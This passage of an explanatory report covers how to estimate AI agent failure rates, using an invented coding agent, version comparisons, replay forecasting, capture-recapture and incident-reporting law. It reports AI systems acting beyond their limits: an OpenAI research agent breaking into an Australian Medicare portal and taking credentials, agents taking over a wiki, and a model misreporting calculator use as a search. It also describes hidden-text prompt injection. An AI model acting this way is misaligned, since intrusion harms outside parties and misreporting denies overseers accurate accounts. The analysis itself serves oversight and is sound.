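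The team should therefore treat the largest losses separately. For permanent losses, it can multiply the upper bound on their frequency by an assumed cost. At 1.9 per million, the 1,600,000 readable sessions would contain three such losses, which would cost $30 million in total, compared with about $400,000 for the ordinary failures. A quarter with no recorded permanent losses doesn't rule out a $30 million cost, although this figure is not a forecast. A customer deciding whether to give the agent access to its main database would need to know it.

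## How changes in the system and its use affect old evidence

The bound of 1.9 permanent losses per million sessions comes from treating the quarter's 1,600,000 readable sessions as one sample. But version A of the invented coding agent ran 1,000,000 of them and version B ran the other 600,000, and customers gave the two versions different work. If the failure rate changed over the quarter, which statisticians call non-stationarity, the quarter's average may describe neither version. The team mainly needs to know the rate for the version customers use now.

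### Four sources of change

A recorded failure rate can change because the system changes, users bring different tasks, attackers adapt, or the developer measures failures differently.

The system includes the model and its standing instructions, tools, safeguards and servers. Pan and colleagues say a reliability claim should rest on results for the exact configuration in use. They also say that a developer who changes a prompt, tool or workflow should document the change and retest whatever it affects. A cloud provider may also alter a command that the coding agent relies on, and such outside changes won't appear in the developer's change log.

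Use can change while the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Part of the variation during deployment may be due to OpenAI's updates to the model's instructions.

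Attackers choose their inputs in response to the system. Suppose the coding agent's developer blocks a trick in which a web page hides instructions in white text. Successful hijacks fall to almost zero, and attackers look for another method. Once somebody publishes one, hijacks can rise to hundreds a week without any change to the agent. The weeks with few hijacks show only that the old methods had stopped working, and are little evidence of how the agent will handle a new one.

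Changes in measurement can look like changes in behaviour. OpenAI's graders, the language models that judge whether an answer is acceptable, changed after the company published its first results for GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues recalculated those results before comparing them with later models. They also found a copying error in their records, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 answers instead of 268. GPT-5.4's rate was 322, so the wrong figure would have made fabrication seem to more than quadruple between the two models, when it rose by about 20%.

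The coding agent's team could make a similar mistake with its detector. Suppose an update to the detector raises its false positive rate from 0.20% to 0.25% on the day version B comes out. The detector then flags about 300 more of B's 600,000 sessions by mistake. If the team still corrects for the old rate, it adds about 376 failures to B's 605. It can avoid this by running one version of the detector over both versions' sessions, if it has kept the logs.

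### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In August and early September 2025, some of Claude's answers became worse although Anthropic had not changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run them:

| Fault | Effect | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Ordinary requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September |
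| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts; obvious syntax errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Late August to 12 September |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected more than others because, after one request went to a wrong server, their next was likely to go there too. On Amazon's cloud service, the error never affected more than 0.18% of requests.

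Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. The evaluations were also noisy, so a small decline was hard to see. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not suggest a single cause.

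Privacy protections also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations. It plans to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers and to build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

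The faults affected the quality of answers, and Anthropic does not report that they caused safety failures. But similar faults could affect a safety metric. Throughout the period, a log that recorded only the model's name would have shown "Sonnet 4" for both good and faulty servers. The coding agent's team should therefore record the server type and configuration with each session, so that it can split last quarter's failures by server as well as by version.

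### When the mix of tasks changes

Per session, version B of the coding agent had 28% fewer failures than version A. The comparison changes once the team separates routine sessions, such as correcting a function, from infrastructure sessions, in which the agent changes servers or databases (all figures invented):

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sessions | 500,000 | 480,000 |
| Failures in routine sessions | 200 | 240 |
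| Infrastructure sessions | 500,000 | 120,000 |
| Failures in infrastructure sessions | 1,200 | 365 |
| Failures per thousand routine sessions | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Failures per thousand infrastructure sessions | 2.40 | 3.04 |
| Failures per thousand sessions overall | 1.40 | 1.01 |

Version B fails about a quarter more often than A on both types of task. Its overall failure rate is lower only because infrastructure sessions, which fail about six times as often as the other type, fell from half of the total to a fifth. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

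To compare the versions fairly, the team has to give them the same mix of tasks. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, write a system's overall failure probability as a sum over types of task:

overall rate = sum of (share of sessions of each type × failure rate for that type).

With A's mix, half routine and half infrastructure, B's rate would be 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 3.04 = 1.77 per thousand, compared with 1.40 for A. With B's mix, 80% routine and 20% infrastructure, A's rate would be 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 2.40 = 0.80, compared with 1.01 for B. Version B's rate is about 26% higher than A's with either mix.

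The right mix depends on the purpose. To forecast next quarter's failures, the team needs the mix it expects next quarter. A customer that uses the agent for infrastructure in 90% of its sessions should expect 2.20 failures per thousand sessions with version A and 2.79 with version B.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it gives half the weight to B's 120,000 infrastructure sessions. If failures are independent and the counts are exact, the 95% interval for 1.77 runs from about 1.61 to 1.93, still clearly above A's rate. If clustering of failures quadruples the variance of the counts, the difference between the versions is barely distinguishable from chance.

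The correction also assumes that sessions within each type are equally risky for both versions. "Infrastructure" includes both restarting a test server and moving a bank's database, and B may have had more of the dangerous jobs. Finer categories would reduce this problem, but some would contain too few failures to give a useful rate. If customers never gave B a certain type of task, reweighting cannot show how B would have handled it.

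The team should also find out why the mix changed. If customers stopped giving the agent infrastructure work because version B had damaged their servers, those failures caused the fall in B's overall rate. The customers who continued may be the ones for whom B worked well, in which case even 1.77 underestimates B's rate for A's former users.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The simplest response to a new version is to ignore all earlier records. Version B had no permanent losses of production data in 600,000 sessions, so using only its records raises the zero-failure bound from 1.9 to 5.0 per million sessions. For infrastructure sessions alone, where such losses seem most likely, 120,000 sessions without a loss give a bound of 25 per million. A developer that releases a version every month and starts afresh each time will never collect enough sessions to support a low bound.

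The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, is nearly this strict. According to Salako and colleagues, it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They think it is reasonable to object that this is too severe, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. They argue that the old evidence is still relevant, but that it is hard to say how much less relevant. Anthropic's routing change was one of the rare cases the standard guards against, because a routine adjustment helped raise the affected share from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour.

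The coding agent's team can keep all 1,600,000 sessions if it knows that B causes permanent losses no more often than A. If B's rate were above 1.9 per million, A's would be at least as high, and so many clean sessions would be unlikely. If the team can defend only a weaker assumption, A's sessions count for less. For example, if B's rate may be up to twice A's, each of A's sessions counts as half a session:

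| Assumption about permanent losses | Equivalent sessions with B | Upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| B's rate is no higher than A's | 1,600,000 | 1.9 |
| At most 1.3 times A's | 1,370,000 | 2.2 |
| At most twice A's | 1,100,000 | 2.7 |
| At most ten times A's | 700,000 | 4.3 |
| A's record says nothing about B | 600,000 | 5.0 |

If infrastructure sessions are more likely to cause losses, these bounds are cautious for B's current mix of tasks, because A did more infrastructure work. But the team would have trouble defending the first row. B has more ordinary failures than A on both types of task, so nothing suggests that it is better at avoiding permanent losses. The second or third row is easier to justify, although the team can't tell from an increase in ordinary failures how much the rarest ones increased.

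An assessor is seldom certain that a replacement system is no worse than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this situation. The new system must have the same function and operating conditions as the old one, as when a nuclear plant replaces its protection system. The assessor states how reliable the old system is and how confident they are that the new one is no worse, and the method again gives the most pessimistic result.

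Suppose the old system is known to fail on one demand in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case expected failure probability is about 10%, because if it is worse, it could fail every time. A few tests without a failure greatly reduce this figure. In a slightly more realistic example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and again 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst case is then about 5.1 failures per thousand demands after ten failure-free tests and 1.04 after 1,000. More such tests cannot bring it below one per thousand unless the assessor has evidence that the old system may have been much better than that.

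Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to start with the old system's probability distribution and update it with the new system's tests, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's failure probability averages about one in 1,000. After 10,000 clean tests of the new system, this method gives an expected failure probability of about 0.8 per 10,000, but the worst case is 1.4 per 10,000, because the new system may have improved only where the old one was poor, and only enough to pass the tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends such methods to the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future.

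The reason for being confident that a changed system is no worse than the old one matters as much as the level of confidence. Salako and colleagues describe adding an independent safety monitor that can only trigger a safe action. In principle, the new system then fails only in situations where the old one would also have failed, which is a strong argument that it is no worse. The argument is weaker for a bug fix, because a fix can introduce another bug. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% confidence as a cautious figure for fixes, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Retraining a language model is riskier than either, because it can change the model's behaviour in many situations unrelated to the fault.

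Reliability growth models similarly assume that developers find and remove the causes of failures, and that use stays stable enough for a falling failure rate to reflect the repairs. Pan and colleagues suggest treating retraining, new policies and tighter safeguards as repairs, but they list accounting for model versions and changing data as a direction for research. The coding agent's reliability did not improve, since B was worse on both types of task. But if its team ignored the change in task mix, it would see failures fall from 1.40 to 1.01 per thousand and might forecast 0.73 for the next version.

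### Detecting a change

If a new version raises the failure rate by 20%, a team needs many sessions to distinguish the increase from chance. For a rate that rises from p₁ to p₂, the usual approximation is

sessions per version ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The coding agent's results depend heavily on how common the failure is:

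| Failure and change | Sessions needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1.4 per thousand, doubling | about 17,000 |
| 1.4 per thousand, 20% rise | about 308,000 |
| 25 per million (near misses), 20% rise | about 17 million |
| 1 per million, 20% rise | about 431 million |

At 1,600,000 readable sessions a quarter, collecting 431 million would take about 67 years for each version. Even for near misses, one version would have to run for almost three years. These figures assume the team finds every failure and has no false alarms. If it compared raw detector flags instead of confirmed failures, the 308,000 would rise to about one million, because most of the flags are false.

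The team can look for a change before the quarter ends by using sequential change detection, which updates a score whenever new data arrive. A common version, the cumulative sum, adds up each period's count minus a reference value and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. Suppose the coding agent has 100,000 sessions a week and normally fails in 140 of them. To detect a 20% rise, to 168 failures, the team sets the reference value midway between 140 and 168, at 154, and raises an alarm when the score passes 30. With 160, 163, 161 and 165 failures in four successive weeks, the score goes from 6 to 15, 22 and 33. The alarm goes off in the fourth week, although no single week's count was far outside the normal range.

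A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. If failures are independent, the threshold of 30 would produce a false alarm less than once in ten years. If failures cluster so that the variance is four times as large, it would produce one roughly every five months. The team should therefore base the threshold on the variation in its own past counts.

Totals can also hide a fault that affects only a few sessions. Suppose 0.8% of the coding agent's sessions went to a faulty type of server where the agent failed ten times as often. Its overall failure rate would rise by only 7%, and detecting that would take about 2.2 million sessions from before the fault began and as many from afterward. If the logs recorded the server type, the team could look at the affected sessions separately. A thousand of them would contain about 14 failures instead of one or two.

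An alarm doesn't identify the source of a change, and some changes don't trigger one. When version B replaced A, a cumulative sum of overall failures would have stayed near zero because of the easier mix of sessions, while separate scores for routine and infrastructure sessions would have risen. But each additional score adds another chance of a false alarm. Slow human review also delays detection, because the team must confirm failures before adding them to the score. Participants in NIST's workshops had no settled answer on how often a developer should monitor, and Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the main difficulties.

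### Replaying past conversations on a new model

A developer can try to forecast how a new model will behave after release by having it answer messages from past conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this at OpenAI. They picked messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next answer. Language-model graders checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims to have finished a task. The categories for misaligned behaviour refine those in a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog about evaluations built from production data. The share of bad answers was the forecast. After release, the same graders measured the rate in real conversations.

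The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the procedure after the model's release. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. The researchers excluded conversations with attached files and all use by business customers, by programmers accessing the models directly, and through the coding tool Codex, so the main results concern ordinary chat.

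For disallowed content, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven of the 13. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replay was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Its better performance on substantial changes is still useful, because developers most need to know about those before release.

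The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. They also compared GPT-5.4's answers in its own conversations with its answers in GPT-5.2's to isolate the effect of using old conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without the errors from the simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

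The coding agent's team could use the same design to check its reweighted comparison. If it gave version B the tasks that A had received, differences in use could no longer explain a higher failure rate. But the agent's actions depend on files and servers as well as on the conversation, and running an unreleased version on live systems could cause the damage the team wants to measure. Williams and colleagues addressed this by using another language model to simulate the tools' responses, working from about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's employees. The simulating model had access to the original record, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. They then tested whether a second model could distinguish real from simulated work. It picked the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked this information and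 49.5% when it had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI could supply its employees' code for the simulation, but the coding agent's developer mostly lacks copies of its customers' files.

Outside researchers are at a disadvantage because companies generally cannot share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI says its replay can detect rare behaviour only down to about one case in 200,000 messages, so a replay would probably miss a permanent data loss that happens once in a million sessions.

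Old conversations also cannot show how users will respond to new behaviour, because users wrote their messages to the old model and the replay stops after the new model's first answer. Suppose version A of the coding agent asked for approval before every deletion, while the next version explains its plan in a long, confident message and asks only once. A replay can show whether that message contains a dangerous command, but not whether customers will read the message or start trusting the agent with databases they used to manage themselves. Simulating several turns would require a model of the user that predicts reactions nobody has observed. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

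The small effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations for GPT-5.4 suggests that users did not change their behaviour much between those two releases. But both were chat models in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the method would work as well after a major change in what a model can do. To observe users' reactions, a developer has to release the new version, preferably to a small, randomly chosen group of customers while the others keep the old one. Random assignment should give the two groups similar tasks, and the developer can measure failures in both groups over the same weeks with the same detector.

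## Estimating what was never logged, reported or shared

So far, the coding agent's team has counted failures only in the 1,600,000 sessions it can read. The developer did not keep logs of the other 400,000, and both the detector and the users miss some failures in the logs that remain. Customers know even less, because they see only what the developer publishes. The team can calculate limits on how much is missing, but the amount depends on contracts, laws and the people who handle the records.

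### How failures drop out of the record

Before an outsider can count a failure, software has to log it, the developer has to keep the log, a detector or a person has to recognise the failure, somebody has to report it inside the company, and the company has to disclose it. Suppose 1,000 failures occur, and the shares that get through at each stage, in order, are 95%, 80%, 80%, 50% and 10% (invented figures). About 30 then become public, because 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.10 ≈ 0.03. An outsider who knew the shares could work back from 30 to 1,000, but only if every kind of failure were equally likely to drop out.

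In practice, the reasons for a loss are usually connected with the kind of failure:

| Stage | Common reasons | Failures most likely to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Not logged | The damage happens on the customer's machine; the developer has promised not to record content | Harm that appears after the session ends |
| Not retained | Contracts require deletion; storage costs money; privacy law limits how long a company may keep personal data | Failures at banks, hospitals and government agencies; failures that take months to notice |
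| Not recognised | The detector misses them; they look like ordinary work | Subtle errors |
| Not reported internally | Staff fear blame, think the case is minor or don't know whom to tell | Near misses; mistakes by the team that would have to report them |
| Not disclosed | Liability, reputation, customers' confidentiality, unrepaired security holes | Failures that harmed outsiders or would embarrass the company |

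This selection can make severe failures look more or less common than they are. Suppose ten of the 1,000 failures are severe. If news coverage forces the company to acknowledge eight of those, and it discloses ten of the other 990, nearly half of the public cases are severe. If the company's lawyers hold back all ten severe cases, the public record contains none. Databases built from news reports tend to make severe failures look more common. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harms that build up slowly or are spread over many people.

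A company can also leave out failures because it has seen them before. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing. OpenAI already knew about the activity, and The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company said it had not disclosed it because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had previously reported. Outsiders cannot calculate how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs without the repeated cases, although publishing one example of each may be a sensible way to inform researchers about new kinds.

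### Bounds for the 400,000 missing sessions

The team estimates that the readable sessions contain 2,005 failures, or 0.125%. What this implies for all 2,000,000 sessions depends on what the team assumes about the 400,000 without logs (all figures invented):

| Assumption about the missing sessions | Failures in them | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None failed | 0 | 0.10% |
| All were routine | 180 | 0.11% |
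| They failed at the readable rate | 501 | 0.13% |
| All were infrastructure sessions | 1,010 | 0.15% |
| They failed at five times the readable rate | 2,506 | 0.23% |
| Every one failed | 400,000 | 20% |

The top and bottom rows are worst-case bounds. They hold regardless of why the logs are missing, but they are too far apart to be of much use. They differ by 20 percentage points, which is the share of sessions that are missing. Reading the surviving logs more carefully would barely change that gap. Even if reviewers found every failure in the 1,600,000 sessions, the overall failure rate could still be anywhere from about 0.1% to about 20%.

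The team has no logs of the missing sessions, so it relies on its general knowledge of the agent to rule out that the agent destroyed data in every one of them. Any range narrower than the worst-case bounds depends on an assumption like this, and comparing the two shows how much of the precision comes from the assumption. If the developer reports only 0.13%, readers may not notice that it has assumed the missing sessions were ordinary.

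The rows for routine and infrastructure sessions use a more modest assumption, that the missing sessions differ from the readable ones only in their mix of tasks. In the readable logs, about 0.045% of routine sessions and 0.25% of infrastructure sessions fail. Under this assumption, the overall rate must be between 0.11% and 0.15%, whatever the mix. For the missing sessions to fail at five times the readable rate, they would all have to be infrastructure work and fail about two and a half times as often as the infrastructure sessions in the readable logs. That could happen if the customers who insist on deletion run old and fragile systems.

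A sensitivity analysis (unrelated to a detector's sensitivity) varies an assumption to find when a conclusion stops being true. Suppose the developer wants to tell customers that fewer than one session in 500 destroys data. That allows 4,000 failures in the quarter. The readable sessions account for 2,005, so the missing ones may contain up to 1,995, which is about four times the readable rate. The claim therefore holds if the missing sessions differ only in task mix, which can at most double the rate, but fails if their rate is five times as high. The team's own count is also uncertain. If the readable sessions contain 2,320 failures, the top of the earlier range, the claim fails once the missing sessions have about three times the readable rate.

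Other records can help the team judge which assumption is realistic. Billing data may show how long the missing sessions were and which version of the agent ran them, but complaints are more informative. If users reported 300 failures from the readable sessions, the missing sessions should have produced about 75 reports at the same failure rate and about 375 at five times that rate. This assumes that both groups of customers report equally often. A bank with strict privacy terms may check the agent's work more closely and report more failures, or it may say nothing to avoid revealing that it lost data.

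In future quarters, the developer could reduce the problem without keeping anyone's files by running the detector on each session before deleting the log, then saving only whether the session was flagged. The detector would flag about 1,200 of the missing sessions if they resembled the readable ones, and about 2,800 if their failure rate were five times as high. The detector's error rates may be different for these customers, and reviewers could not check the flags afterwards, but the developer would still know much more than it does from a count of sessions alone.

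### Capture-recapture

Worst-case bounds work when the team knows how many sessions are missing. The team does not know how many failures it has overlooked in the sessions it can read, but capture-recapture estimates that number from the overlap between two incomplete lists of failures.

Ecologists use the method to count animals. If they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch another 100, of which 20 have marks, they infer that they had marked about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 500. In general,

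total ≈ (number on the first list × number on the second list) / number on both lists.

The coding agent's team has two lists of failures in the readable sessions (all figures are invented). Users reported 300 failures, and reviewers confirmed 1,604 among the sessions that the detector flagged. The two lists share 120 failures, so the estimated total is 300 × 1,604 / 120 = 4,010. Together the lists contain 1,784 different failures, which leaves about 2,226 that are on neither.

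The new estimate of 4,010 failures is twice the earlier one of 2,005, which assumed the detector's sensitivity was 0.80. But the detector flagged only 120 of the 300 failures that users reported, or 40%. Chance doesn't explain the gap between the estimates, since the 95% range for the new one is roughly 3,500 to 4,600. If 4,010 is right and the 400,000 missing sessions failed at the same rate as the readable ones, they add about 1,000 failures, up from the earlier figure of about 500.

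The method depends on the two lists being independent, meaning that the detector is as likely to flag a failure that a user reported as one that no user reported. If users and the detector tend to catch the same conspicuous failures, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. For example, both are likely to catch a deleted directory, but both may miss a slightly altered database record. If each tends to catch failures that the other misses, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. This could happen if users mostly report damage that appears after the session, which the detector cannot pick up.

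The strength of the dependence can be expressed as an odds ratio. It is the odds that the detector flags a reported failure, divided by the odds that it flags an unreported one. Of the failures on only one list, 180 come from users and 1,484 from the detector, so

failures on neither list = odds ratio × (180 × 1,484) / 120.

| Odds ratio | Failures on neither list | Total failures | Detector's sensitivity |
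|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 223 | 2,007 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1,113 | 2,897 | 55% |
| 1 (independent) | 2,226 | 4,010 | 40% |
| 2 | 4,452 | 6,236 | 26% |

All four rows fit the two lists equally well. The original sensitivity of 80% could be correct if the detector catches 40% of the failures that users report and about 87% of those they don't. The team would be wrong to assume such a strong dependence without a reason, and just as wrong to accept 4,010 merely because the formula produces it.

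Poor matching inflates the estimate, as negative dependence does. If the team failed to link another 60 user reports to the flagged sessions they concern, the true overlap is 180 and the estimate falls to about 2,670. The team should check the unmatched reports by hand before it concludes that its detector misses most failures.

A third list, such as internal incident reports, would let the team estimate how pairs of lists depend on each other. The team would still have to assume that no group of failures is missing from all three for the same reason. The earlier check of 4,000 unflagged sessions with destructive commands is a more direct test. It should find about ten missed failures if the detector's sensitivity is 80%, but about 60 if it is 40%. Chance is very unlikely to obscure a difference that large.

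If an outside analyst applied capture-recapture to the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, the estimate would be far too low as a count of all incidents. Both sources draw heavily on news reports, so an incident that no journalist covers is likely to be missing from both. The estimate would mainly cover incidents that could have made the news.

Incident reporting can be nearly complete. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One central system supplies most of these reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff account for 7% of the reports in the database and add information to another 7% that duplicate other sources. Medical reporting also benefits from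 several sources. In an emergency-room study that Wei and Heim cite, healthcare staff identified new incidents most often, but patients, families and risk managers also found some.

The 91% figure should not be applied to AI. A bird strike happens at a known time and often leaves a dent or a carcass as evidence, and pilots and airports have long had a place to report it. Few failures of a coding agent are that easy to recognise. But AI incident reporting should likewise be open to more than one group, and the reports should include enough detail for an analyst to find duplicates.

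### What the law requires developers to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps, but the laws that exist cover only a small part of what can go wrong:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | National authorities, within 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 otherwise |
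| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
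| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | State authorities, from 2027 |

None of these laws requires the reports to be made public. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different parts of the EU system, which are not required to combine them. As of December 2026, the duties in Article 55 and SB 53 apply, but the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. Article 73 is in the same chapter of the AI Act as the monitoring duty in Article 72, so its starting date is similarly unclear, and it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

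Sidhu and colleagues set out four forms of California's "critical safety incident". The first is accessing, stealing or altering a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, where this results in death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

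If the invented coding agent's developer is subject to these laws, it would probably have to report none of the agent's estimated 2,005 failures. Nobody died, and as far as the team knows, no customer permanently lost production data. The regulator's file for that quarter would then be empty, and a reader who took it for a complete record would conclude that the agent never failed. Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU and the two American states that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Wei and Heim do count a Chinese regulation from 2023, but it requires companies to report illegal content, which most agent failures don't involve.

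Gomez and colleagues tested their own eight-part framework on ten incidents to find what reporting rules tend to miss. They identify several weaknesses in the EU and Californian laws. Most reporting triggers require confirmed harm, yet a developer may see a model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. The laws also treat each incident separately. In 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual deepfakes, generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. The whole series was clearly worse than any single image, which might count as moderately severe. EU rules for banks and other financial companies already require them to combine computer incidents that share a cause.

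Some harm has no clear beginning or end, such as a chatbot's gradual effect on the mental health of many users. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers measure the normal level of such harm and report an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution. Like the cumulative sum that the coding agent's team could use, this method detects changes, so it misses a harmful level that stays constant. Their test used ten incidents that the researchers chose themselves, so it shows what kinds of case the rules can miss but not what share of all incidents goes unreported.

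Voluntary practice does not make up for the narrow laws. In a November 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The EU code of practice does require its signatories to watch outside sources such as news reports, let users and other third parties report incidents, send updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and keep the documentation for at least five years. But the five-year rule applies only to incidents that somebody has recognised. If a company deletes ordinary logs after 30 days and learns of a harm after 60, it may have little left to document.

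### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It was an internal research model without the usual safeguards, and its task was to find out how much governments spend on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

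| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
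| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, from Tom's Hardware, counts one more day before the notice because it uses the US date, 18 June.

More than half of the delay passed before anyone at OpenAI recognised the breach. The company found it only after the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (quoted in Information Age). If OpenAI had deleted the records of those runs after 30 days, it would probably never have found the breach. The agency had not noticed anything either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy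 officer, agreed that the breach might not have become known without the company's email.

OpenAI then waited another 29 days. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform people even with partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also attributed the delay to staff treating the breach as a technical matter and looking for technical contacts. The agency added to the delay by checking the inbox once a day and taking days to pass the news on.

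The first notice was inaccurate despite the delay. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. The company's later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Both accounts say that the agent did not access individual patients' records. An earlier notice, marked as provisional and corrected as needed, would have served the agency better.

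The breach also shows that the most recent months in any incident record look safer than they were, because some of their failures have yet to surface. An assessment of OpenAI's agents written on 1 August would have missed the June intrusion at Medicare. An analyst who knows how long past reports took can correct for this delay. Suppose that, in earlier quarters, the coding agent's team learned of only half of all eventually reported failures within a month. It should then double the count for the latest month, provided that people are reporting as quickly as before. The correction can't account for failures that nobody ever reports.

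OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties immediately. KBC reports that the company watches training runs in real time and told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving agents that did things nobody intended. Information Age reports that the company's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

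### The case for confidentiality and the case for disclosure

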